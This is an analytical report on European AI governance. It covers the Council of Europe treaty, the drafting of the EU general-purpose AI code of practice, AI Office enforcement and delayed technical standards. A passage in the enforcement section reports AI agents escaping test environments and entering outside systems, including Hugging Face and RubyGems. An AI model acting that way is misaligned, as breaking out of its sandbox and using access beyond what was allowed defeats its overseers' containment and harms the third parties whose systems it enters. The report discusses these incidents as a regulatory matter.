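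The comparison probably overstates how far the negotiators retreated. All four of the weakened clauses have an asterisk in the 2023 draft, which means that the committee's chair had proposed them but the committee had not yet discussed them. Governments may never have been willing to accept them. The table therefore compares what the chair proposed with what states would sign. The proposals were diluted, but states did not give up anything they had already agreed to.

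Most of the final treaty scores two of the six points, because it names an addressee ("each Party") and uses "shall". Clauses that add "as appropriate" arguably lose the second point. The reporting duty scores four, since it also specifies an act and a deadline. The treaty attaches no sanction to any duty. Each state appoints its own oversight body, which must be independent, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Courts may make the treaty somewhat more enforceable. Hoxtell suggests that national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, could use it when they apply existing rights to AI.

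Hoxtell's description of the outcome on companies as an opt-in slightly understates the duty, because every state must address the risks that companies create and declare how it will do so. States may choose the method, and the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows how widely their choices differ. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, Ukraine will take unspecified "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on the AI Act. A company could therefore face detailed legal duties in one member of the treaty and almost none in another, even though both governments comply with it.

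### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe's convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three of the organisation's member states, have ratified it. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

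The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none has ratified. Even if four countries had ratified in the first days of December 2026, the treaty would not have taken effect before April 2027.

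The delay is not unusual for a treaty, because parliaments often have to change domestic law first. But Hoxtell considers the United States, which signed on the first day, highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. European negotiators had accepted weaker terms on companies to get the United States to join. If Hoxtell is right, the other parties will have loosened the treaty for a country that isn't bound by it. They could in principle tighten it again, but an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

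### Do principles lead to law?

Defenders reply that soft texts are a first step because governments get used to the general aims they agree on and later turn them into law. Metzinger partly accepted this in 2019, when he called the guidelines "an excellent first step" in his slides but complained that industry had dominated the work.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the best evidence that an advisory group's principles can become enforceable. Its preamble cites the expert group's guidelines and repeats their seven headings, which include human oversight, data governance and transparency. The Act makes several of these legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The table shows what happened to the more specific ideas.

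| Idea | Expert group's guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A concern | Banned where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Identifying people by their faces | A concern | Police may not do it live in public places, with exceptions such as terrorist threats |
| AI that conceals what it is | A concern | Providers must make sure people know, unless it is obvious |
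| Autonomous weapons | A concern | Outside the Act, which excludes military systems |
| Long-term risks of very capable AI | A footnote | Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" |
| Explaining decisions that greatly affect people | "Should be possible" to demand | A right to an explanation, for certain high-risk systems |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | Before development | Before use, and only for some users of high-risk systems |

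Three of the four red lines that Metzinger described later became law in narrower form, enforced by fines. The Act's preamble also lists problems of controlling models among the systemic risks, which covers part of the subject that two members had threatened to resign over. The Act went further than the group's compromises on these points, but it left most of the guidelines' recommendations on the environment and society voluntary and omitted weapons altogether.

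This shows that ideas moved from the guidelines to the statute or at least appeared in both. It is harder to show that the Act depended on the guidelines. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking to become Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days, so there was already political demand for a law. The Commission's February 2020 discussion paper disappointed many members of the expert group. Two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

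The group's second report may have mattered more than its first. In June 2019, two months after publishing guidelines without red lines, the group recommended that the EU ban the mass scoring of individuals. Its members were the same, but its task was now to advise on policy. The Commission's request seems to have affected the firmness of the text more than the group's size did.

Critics reply that ethical debate can delay law instead of preparing it. Metzinger's slides define "ethics-washing" as organising such debates to postpone, avoid or replace regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, likewise argues that governments and companies often treat ethics as an easy alternative to legislating. The expert group is a small example of such delay. Klöver and Fanta report that it suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish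 the guidelines in time, and that it had not resumed by April. This delay was short compared with the five years between the guidelines and the Act. Companies benefited from the suspension, but nobody has shown that industry caused it.

The OECD's clearest contribution to law was its definition of an AI system. Revised in November 2023, it describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI Act uses nearly the same words but requires some degree of autonomy, whereas the OECD only notes that autonomy varies. The Council of Europe followed the OECD more closely. Its July 2023 draft treaty defined AI by the statistical and mathematical methods involved, but the final treaty adopted the OECD's wording almost unchanged.

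A definition is unusually easy to borrow because it imposes no duty by itself, and both governments and companies gain if "AI system" means the same in every country. Hoxtell notes that business representatives in the treaty talks asked for the OECD's definition. Large consensus bodies can evidently write precise text when it demands little of their members. The OECD had no fines, deadlines or risk categories for the AI Act to borrow.

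Outside the EU, principles have mostly not led to binding law. The OECD has recorded more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, and Hoxtell notes that the vast majority are non-binding. Almost every country has adopted UNESCO's recommendation, but few have turned it into binding duties for developers. The EU had a commission that could propose a law and a parliament and council that could pass it. Principles tend to stay non-binding where no such institution takes them up.

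A precise protocol could still follow the Council of Europe's treaty, as the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention on ozone. The treaty's preamble provides for "further instruments" on specific issues. Slow ratification need not prevent this, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention took effect. But in the ozone negotiations, the United States pushed for strict limits, and industry was already developing substitutes for the small number of chemicals involved. No government has yet pushed for strict limits in the AI treaty, and the two powers that shaped it each used their influence to exclude something from it.

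## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: a thousand consulted, thirteen drafters

Unlike the OECD and UNESCO principles, the EU's code of practice had a law behind it. The AI Act already obliged developers of general-purpose models to document them, to have a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce systemic risks. It gave little detail on how to do this. The European Commission consulted about 1,000 participants on the missing detail and left the writing to 13 experts.

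Codes of practice entered the AI Act late. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had proposed them for general-purpose models. The idea probably comes from a November 2023 paper by the French, German and Italian governments, which opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The EU institutions then negotiated Article 56 behind closed doors. It lets companies help draw up a code but has officials judge it.

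### Nine months to write it

Article 56 lists what a code should cover, including the types of systemic risk and the measures for managing them. A code should also contain commitments, "including key performance indicators as appropriate", according to Holistic AI's copy of *Article 56*. The code was due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act took effect. The article doesn't specify who should write the text or how to settle disagreements, so the Commission's AI Office designed the procedure.

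| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants and public consultation | — |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary | 62 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages | 45 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages | 35 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four documents | 82 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, in three chapters | 121 |

The AI Office divided the plenary into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the discussions and wrote the text. The AI Office chose them from independent experts who had put themselves forward.

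At each working-group meeting, ten participants chosen in advance could speak. If all four groups met once in each of the three planned rounds, there were 120 speaking slots for nearly 1,000 people. Everyone else had to rely on written comments, due within two weeks. After comments on the first draft closed, the drafters had about three weeks to read them and publish a second draft almost twice as long as the first, so they probably could not consider every comment carefully.

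Model providers could also give input in workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the first workshop to 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and schedules a fourth round for late March 2025. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. They took another round of comments after the third draft, and the final text came out 69 days after the legal deadline.

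The 13 drafters did not really work as one team. By the third draft, the chapters differed so much in style that they read like separate documents. Two law professors wrote the copyright chapter in dense legal language, the transparency chapter had a form for companies to fill in, and the safety chapter ran to 61 pages with drawings and a glossary.

### What changed between the drafts

The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models, and so do the first two rows of the table.

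| Provision | Earlier draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | First draft: "sufficient" independent testing before release | Outside evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions | More precise |
| Risks that every provider must assess | First draft: six types, including large-scale discrimination | Four types, plus a search for others | Narrower |
| Performance indicators | Second draft: attached to the measures | None | Less precise |
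| Training data bought or obtained from others | Third draft: reasonable efforts to check that its collectors respected copyright | None | Weaker |

**External evaluation** divided the participants most clearly. Safety organisations wanted people outside the company to test models before release. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, objected that compulsory outside assessment went beyond the Act. The drafters kept the requirement but exempted providers whose model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or who looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

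Both exceptions leave room for argument because the company first judges whether its model is comparably safe and who is "adequately qualified", though the AI Office can disagree. A company that finds no evaluator must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The clause scores at least five on the six questions used earlier, with doubt only about whether the required act is measurable. It names the provider, uses mandatory language, sets a point in time, assigns a regulator to check compliance, and rests on a law with fines.

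OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration, which called for outside testing only "where appropriate". They also signed the code, which is backed by a statute, and so accepted a much firmer version of nearly the same duty.

**The list of risks** became shorter. The first draft named cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list that companies could choose to consider. Several of the Parliament's former negotiators on the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, protested to the Commission that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected politicians had agreed.

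Developers had an interest in a short list of systemic risks, but there was also a legal argument for one. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably falls outside that definition because a simple model that sorts job applications can discriminate too. The AI Office had suggested, in a box in the second draft, that its own guidelines might be a better place for this question.

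The final text restored part of what the third draft had removed. Every provider must assess the four fixed risks and look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) accordingly lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four. Companies still have more control over these other risks than over the four named in the code, because they must first identify them.

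Performance indicators appeared in only one draft of the code. These are measures of whether a company is keeping a commitment, such as the share of safety reports delivered on time. Industry groups had criticised the second draft as too prescriptive, and the third had no indicators. Dropping them diluted the code by making it less precise, although Article 56 asks for indicators only "as appropriate".

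Other clauses of the final code set specific deadlines that the Act lacks. A provider must review its safety framework at least every 12 months and update its risk report on its most capable models at least every six months. Companies that build products on a model can request information about it and should normally receive that information within 14 days. The number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final text, partly because the drafters merged overlapping ones, so the count is a poor measure of strictness.

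Publishers, authors and other rightsholders had wanted developers to check data they obtained from someone else, but the final copyright chapter contains no such duty. Although many rightsholders took part in the process, only developers could refuse to sign.

### Who influenced the drafters

Two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that the procedure favoured large technology companies. Developers had workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups often had to type questions into an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Nemitz and Oueslati warned in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a few American companies were gaining influence over the text at the expense of other participants. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official, and Oueslati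 worked at The Future Society, a non-profit that took part in the process.

The critics' description of unequal access is largely undisputed, since the Commission itself announced the workshops. It is harder to establish what the access achieved, because the drafters did not generally attribute changes to particular commenters, and companies could have made the same points in writing or directly to the Commission. The loss of the indicators and the copyright check fits the critics' account, but the survival of external evaluation fits it much less well.

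Industry complained of the opposite problem. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Google signed but said that parts of the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

External evaluation is a fair test of this complaint. The duty to evaluate in Article 55 of the Act does not require anyone outside the company to take part, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The code goes further by making external testing the default, so a signatory gives up a choice that the Act left open. But no company has to sign, and one that prefers internal testing can stay out and try to persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough.

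Neither account gives much support to the idea that having 1,000 participants diluted the text. The pressure to loosen it came mainly from a small group of companies whose signatures the Commission wanted. Those companies would have mattered just as much in a process with 20 participants, and perhaps more, because fewer people would have been there to defend the stricter clauses.

### How a voluntary code gains force

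The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the code, but it can fine any provider, signatory or not, that breaches its duties under the AI Act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, while one with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million, even if that exceeds its turnover.

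Signing the code has advantages besides offering a ready way to show compliance. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. Still, the code is only evidence of compliance. A harmonised technical standard would give companies a stronger legal position because it carries a presumption of compliance, but the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models when the code came out.

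The Commission could write common rules itself if the drafting failed, which also gave companies a reason to help finish a text they partly disliked. Otherwise they might have faced rules they had no part in writing.

The Commission seems to have lost its power to give a code "general validity", which on one reading would have made the code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. A 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus amended Article 56, and Holistic AI's copy of the amended version does not mention general validity. If the power is gone, companies that don't sign can be more confident that their own methods will remain an option. The amendment also makes the Commission responsible for assessing codes, a job the AI Office and the AI Board previously shared, and requires it to take "utmost account" of the member states' opinion.

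### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, although the Act also covers Chinese models sold in the EU.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Article 56 provides for partial signing only by companies whose models pose no systemic risk, which can leave out the part on systemic risk. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway and said the company would have to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. In practice, companies can now accept or reject each of the code's three chapters separately.

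Splitting the code into chapters probably limited the effect of disagreement. If companies had been required to sign all three chapters or none, xAI might have rejected the safety chapter because of its objection to the copyright rules, or the drafters might have weakened those rules to prevent this. But the split also lets companies choose the duties that suit them. The drafters were evidently willing to lose some signatures, because they did not design the text to satisfy Meta and xAI on every point.

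### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties during the code's first year. Its powers over providers began on 2 August 2026, but only for models released since the duties began in August 2025. For older models, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the Commission. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the main powers article by article.

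| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others do so, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving a false or incomplete answer or for refusing access to a model. Before ordering any measures, it will usually hold a dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. An enforcement case could therefore end with a detailed duty worked out between one company and the regulator.

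Staffing is a weaker point. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A few weeks later, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36. The difference may come from vacancies or from who counts as a member, and it matters little given the size of the task. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

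The AI Office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can ask the European Commission to demand information from a company under Article 91 of the AI Act. The office also has channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on someone else's model. Cornelißen reports that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

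### The first requests for information

On 1 September 2026 the Commission said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, which it did not name (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). The letters had gone out the week before, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits an interview on 26 August, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

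Reports differ on what the Commission asked the 30 companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The most likely explanation is that most letters dealt with copyright and transparency, and only a few companies had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, give outside evaluators access and monitor use after release.

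*The Star* describes these requests as a preliminary to a possible formal investigation. A company that ignores the first request receives a second, and only then risks a fine for not answering. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, who called the requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act.

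In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

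Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission holds that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, points out that the Act is built like a product safety law, around a product's arrival on the market. A model that attacks a company during internal testing may never have reached the market. Better drafting of the code could not have solved this problem, because a code can add detail to the Act's duties but cannot extend them to models the Act doesn't cover.

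The code may still help the regulator here. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that officials check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Those commitments give officials more specific questions to ask than the Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk. But according to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

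The duties are enforceable, and the Commission has used its power to demand information, but it does not appear to have fined any provider under these powers by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation by a new regulator, and fines may come much later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

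### A smaller process for marking AI-generated content

The Commission soon repeated the procedure with fewer people. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to mark content that AI has generated or altered, so that software can detect it, and to label deepfakes. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how. Six independent experts wrote it after three rounds of consultation with just over 187 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026.

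| | General-purpose AI code | Marking code |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 | Just over 187 |
| Drafters | 13 | 6 |
| Time from launch to publication | Just over 11 months | About 9 months |
| Signatories | 21, plus 1 for one chapter | More than 180 |

The second process had less than a fifth of the participants but was only about two months faster. It also had a narrower subject and an existing procedure to copy, either of which could explain the difference. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that consulting fewer people would save much time.

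The marking code's larger number of signatures is not a sign of greater success either, because any business that provides or uses generative AI in the EU can sign it, while only a limited number of companies develop general-purpose models. Many of the marking code's signatories may also have little to change.

The text mixes firm and flexible requirements. Providers are to use machine-readable marks that are effective, reliable and hard to remove, but only "as far as technically feasible". The code offers an optional official EU icon for labels, in three versions. The Commission stresses that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act and that it separates legally required measures from voluntary ones, perhaps because companies had complained loudly that the earlier code went too far.

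As with the earlier code, companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, but the European Commission leaves the judgement to market surveillance authorities, which are often national. The AI Office handles AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, while national regulators handle most of the rest. Regulators could therefore disagree about whether a mark was "technically feasible" even when two companies followed the same clause. The duty to mark content took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, so regulators have had almost no time to test it.

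## European technical standards for AI: consensus, delay and a smaller drafting group

The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards instead. The Act sets fairly general requirements for providers, such as managing risks, keeping logs and allowing human oversight, and the standards specify how to meet them. According to the European Commission, following a listed standard gives providers a "presumption of conformity", which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

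Suppose a regulator doubts that a recruitment tool keeps adequate logs. A provider that designed its own logging method has to persuade the regulator that the method satisfies the Act, but if the provider followed a listed logging standard, the regulator has to show that the tool breaks the law anyway. Many providers will probably prefer the standard for this reason.

A large committee writes the European technical standards for AI by consensus. So far, delay has been a more obvious problem than the vagueness we would expect if large bodies tend to write vague texts.

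### Who writes the standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two associations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's May 2025 meeting in Stavanger, Norway, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Over 1,000 more specialists belonged to "mirror committees", which work out each country's position. The regular core is probably smaller. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 195 participants were eligible for a survey that spring.

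A standard normally passes through five steps:

1. A working group of experts drafts the text and settles comments by consensus.
2. The Commission checks whether the draft is likely to meet the Act's requirements.
3. In a public enquiry, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the 34 national members vote.
4. The members vote again on the final text, in what CEN and CENELEC call the Formal Vote.
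5. The Commission assesses the published standard and decides whether to list it.

In standards work, consensus usually means that nobody maintains a serious objection, which is less than unanimity. A standard passes the national vote if enough members favour it and those members represent enough of the population, so no single country can block it. The Commission can in effect block a standard by refusing to list it, because an unlisted standard creates no presumption of conformity.

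The formula for unanimity therefore doesn't apply to the national vote. It may describe the working groups better, because an expert who dislikes the response to a comment can ask the group to reconsider. The risk management group had to review more than 400 such requests in late 2025.

### Two missed deadlines

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
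| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes; JTC 21 expects drafts to reach public consultation over the summer |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | The first draft goes to public enquiry; CEN and CENELEC aim to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | The first draft fails the national vote |
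| Mid-2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a revised version |
| August 2026 | The second deadline passes with the other main standards unfinished |

The summer 2025 forecast comes from ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which already warned of delays. In September 2025, JTC 21 gave EU governments three reasons for the delay, listed in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025): the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among varied interests took time, and many experts new to drafting standards had joined.

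Commission officials gave a different explanation, linking the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's newsletter of December 2025. A committee with hundreds of experts can still be short of expertise if few of them understand machine learning, EU law and standards drafting, or have time to write. ETUC also used the newsletter to ask for more contributions to the draft on datasets, so at least one group had too few people doing the work.

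The timetable was also optimistic from the start. The Commission first requested standards more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began drafting them for requirements that legislators could still change.

Only two of these causes depend much on the committee's size. Consensus probably takes longer with more participants, and a committee that grows quickly will contain many beginners. But a committee of 30 would also have had to work out how to measure the accuracy of an AI system, with fewer people to do it.

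### Delay in internet standards

Simcoe (2012) tested another explanation in *Standard Setting Committees*, that standards take longer when companies have more money at stake in the details. The study covers the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical rules. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a large commercial market, the IETF took longer and longer to finish its standards.

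In Simcoe's model, all participants want a common standard, but each gains most from a version close to its own technology. A consensus rule lets participants hold out for a better deal, and they hold out longer when the choice of version is worth more to them.

This is hard to test because the IETF was also growing. Simcoe partly deals with the problem by comparing IETF documents that set standards with those that only give information, since both kinds go through similar review. Growth, inexperience and slow editing should delay both, whereas a dispute over the official design should mainly delay the standards. Simcoe used the private sector's share of participation as a rough measure of commercial stakes. Where that share was higher, standards took longer relative to the other documents. Simcoe links the overall slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard.

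This finding is evidence that the number of participants alone doesn't explain delay, although companies may also be drawn to the technically hardest subjects, which would take longer anyway. It may apply only loosely to JTC 21, because internet companies' products have to work together and the companies lose business without a common standard. A provider of recruitment software can sell its product without a European standard for logging, so it has less reason to compromise quickly.

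A similar test on JTC 21 would need to know who its experts work for, and the committee does not publish its membership.

### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a draft that passed the national vote at the enquiry stage could skip the Formal Vote. JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version.

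The boards' plan for a smaller drafting group is the closest thing to an experiment on group size in European AI standards, since the committee, the subject and the legal mandate stayed the same while the number of drafters was supposed to fall. The boards did not reduce the number of people consulted. Working-group experts who had helped draft the standards would instead comment on other people's text, much as the plenary did for the EU code of practice.

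ETUC's November 2025 newsletter reports that some of those experts objected to the boards' decisions, and that JTC 21's chair prepared an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. The boards defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the public enquiry would still be open to everyone.

Choosing experts who were already active could leave unions and consumer groups even less represented in the small drafting group than in the committee as a whole. ETUC (2026) complained in a presentation to standards officials that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. Trade unions have a right to give an opinion, which they described as having "limited teeth", but votes belong to the 34 national bodies. To influence all of these bodies, the unions would need an expert in each country, and they do not have that many. A large company with offices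 across Europe can manage this more easily.

Skipping the Formal Vote could also allow a standard to be used before known errors are fixed. A national body might approve a draft at the enquiry stage while pointing out a serious error, which the working group could normally correct before the Formal Vote. Without that vote, companies could already be using the standard, with its presumption of conformity, while JTC 21 prepared a correction. The Commission could still refuse to list the standard, so skipping the vote transferred some responsibility for catching errors from the national bodies to the Commission.

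### What happened to the drafts

By early December 2026, only one of the main standards, EN 18286, appears to have been finished. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the standard's approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July as the adoption date. The Commission's decision to list the standard took effect on 14 October.

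The small drafting group deserves little credit for this standard. The quality management working group had unanimously agreed on its draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, so it was probably not one of the six drafts.

The draft's later history also suggests that a small group would not have solved the main problem. Although the working group was unanimous, the draft failed both tests in the national vote, and the enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to each comment, and the group set aside five days in London in March 2026 for requests to reconsider those responses. Discussing every comment in a 40-hour week would have left less than two minutes for each. The members approved a revised version about five months after the failed vote. The shortcut required a positive result at the enquiry stage, so it could not be used for a draft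 that the members had rejected.

The other main standards were still in development in July 2026, according to a status list in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

| Subject | Position in late 2025 | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry | Adopted |
| Risk management | Over 400 requests to reconsider; draft finished in December | In development |
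| Logging, transparency and human oversight | One draft, due to enter enquiry in January 2026 | Three separate drafts, with logging apparently in enquiry |
| Accuracy and robustness | One draft, due to enter enquiry in February 2026 | No longer under that title in the list of major standards |
| Cybersecurity | Under heavy revision after Commission criticism | Apparently in enquiry |
| Bias; datasets | Two working drafts expected around the end of the year | In development |
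| Conformity assessment | Draft due to enter enquiry by February 2026 | In development |

The entries for logging and cybersecurity rely on two CEN-CENELEC drafts, *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026), whose Slovenian editions are dated 1 July 2026. National bodies publish drafts for comment, so both had probably reached the enquiry stage by then. If so, logging was about five months behind the plan JTC 21 made after the boards' decision.

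The risk management group had set aside material for a catalogue of risks to finish its standard sooner, and planned to return to it in 2026 as a separate project. A provider using the first version may therefore get a procedure for finding risks without a catalogue of what to look for. There is no sign that a reluctant member demanded this loss of detail.

The Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and found that it needed a series of improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity, so the drafting team rewrote it. This took time, but unlike pledges and declarations, the standards have an outside reviewer that can withhold legal effect if a committee agrees on something too weak.

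It is unclear whether the small group worked as the boards intended. ETUC's newsletters of December 2025 and February 2026 describe editors, drafting teams and a three-day workshop on bias and datasets, but no single group finishing six drafts. JTC 21 may have carried out the request through several smaller teams. Even if the drafts sped up, the group's size would be only one possible reason, because the boards had also frozen unrelated new projects in September and JTC 21 had put strict time limits on dealing with comments. Comparing the six drafts with the others would also be misleading, because the boards chose those six for being late, and they may have been the hardest.

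The lack of public records makes this harder to judge. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, describes a complaint that the public cannot see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. On 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders know far more about what changed in the EU's voluntary code, because its drafters published three drafts, than about what changed in the standards, which have greater legal effect.

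### Postponing the high-risk rules

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, took effect and postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
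| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The lawmakers named late standards as a reason in the regulation's preamble. They also cited the slow creation of national authorities and the late arrival of guidance and of "common specifications", which the Commission can write itself when standards are missing. Even if JTC 21 had met its first deadline, some countries would still have had no authority ready to enforce the rules.

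The Act did not require lawmakers to wait for the standards. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies could legally have complied without them, though at greater cost and with less certainty. The postponement was also part of a wider package to reduce the burden of digital rules on business, which had political support for other reasons. The late standards were probably the best practical argument for postponing the rules, but it is impossible to tell whether lawmakers would have done so if the standards had been on time.

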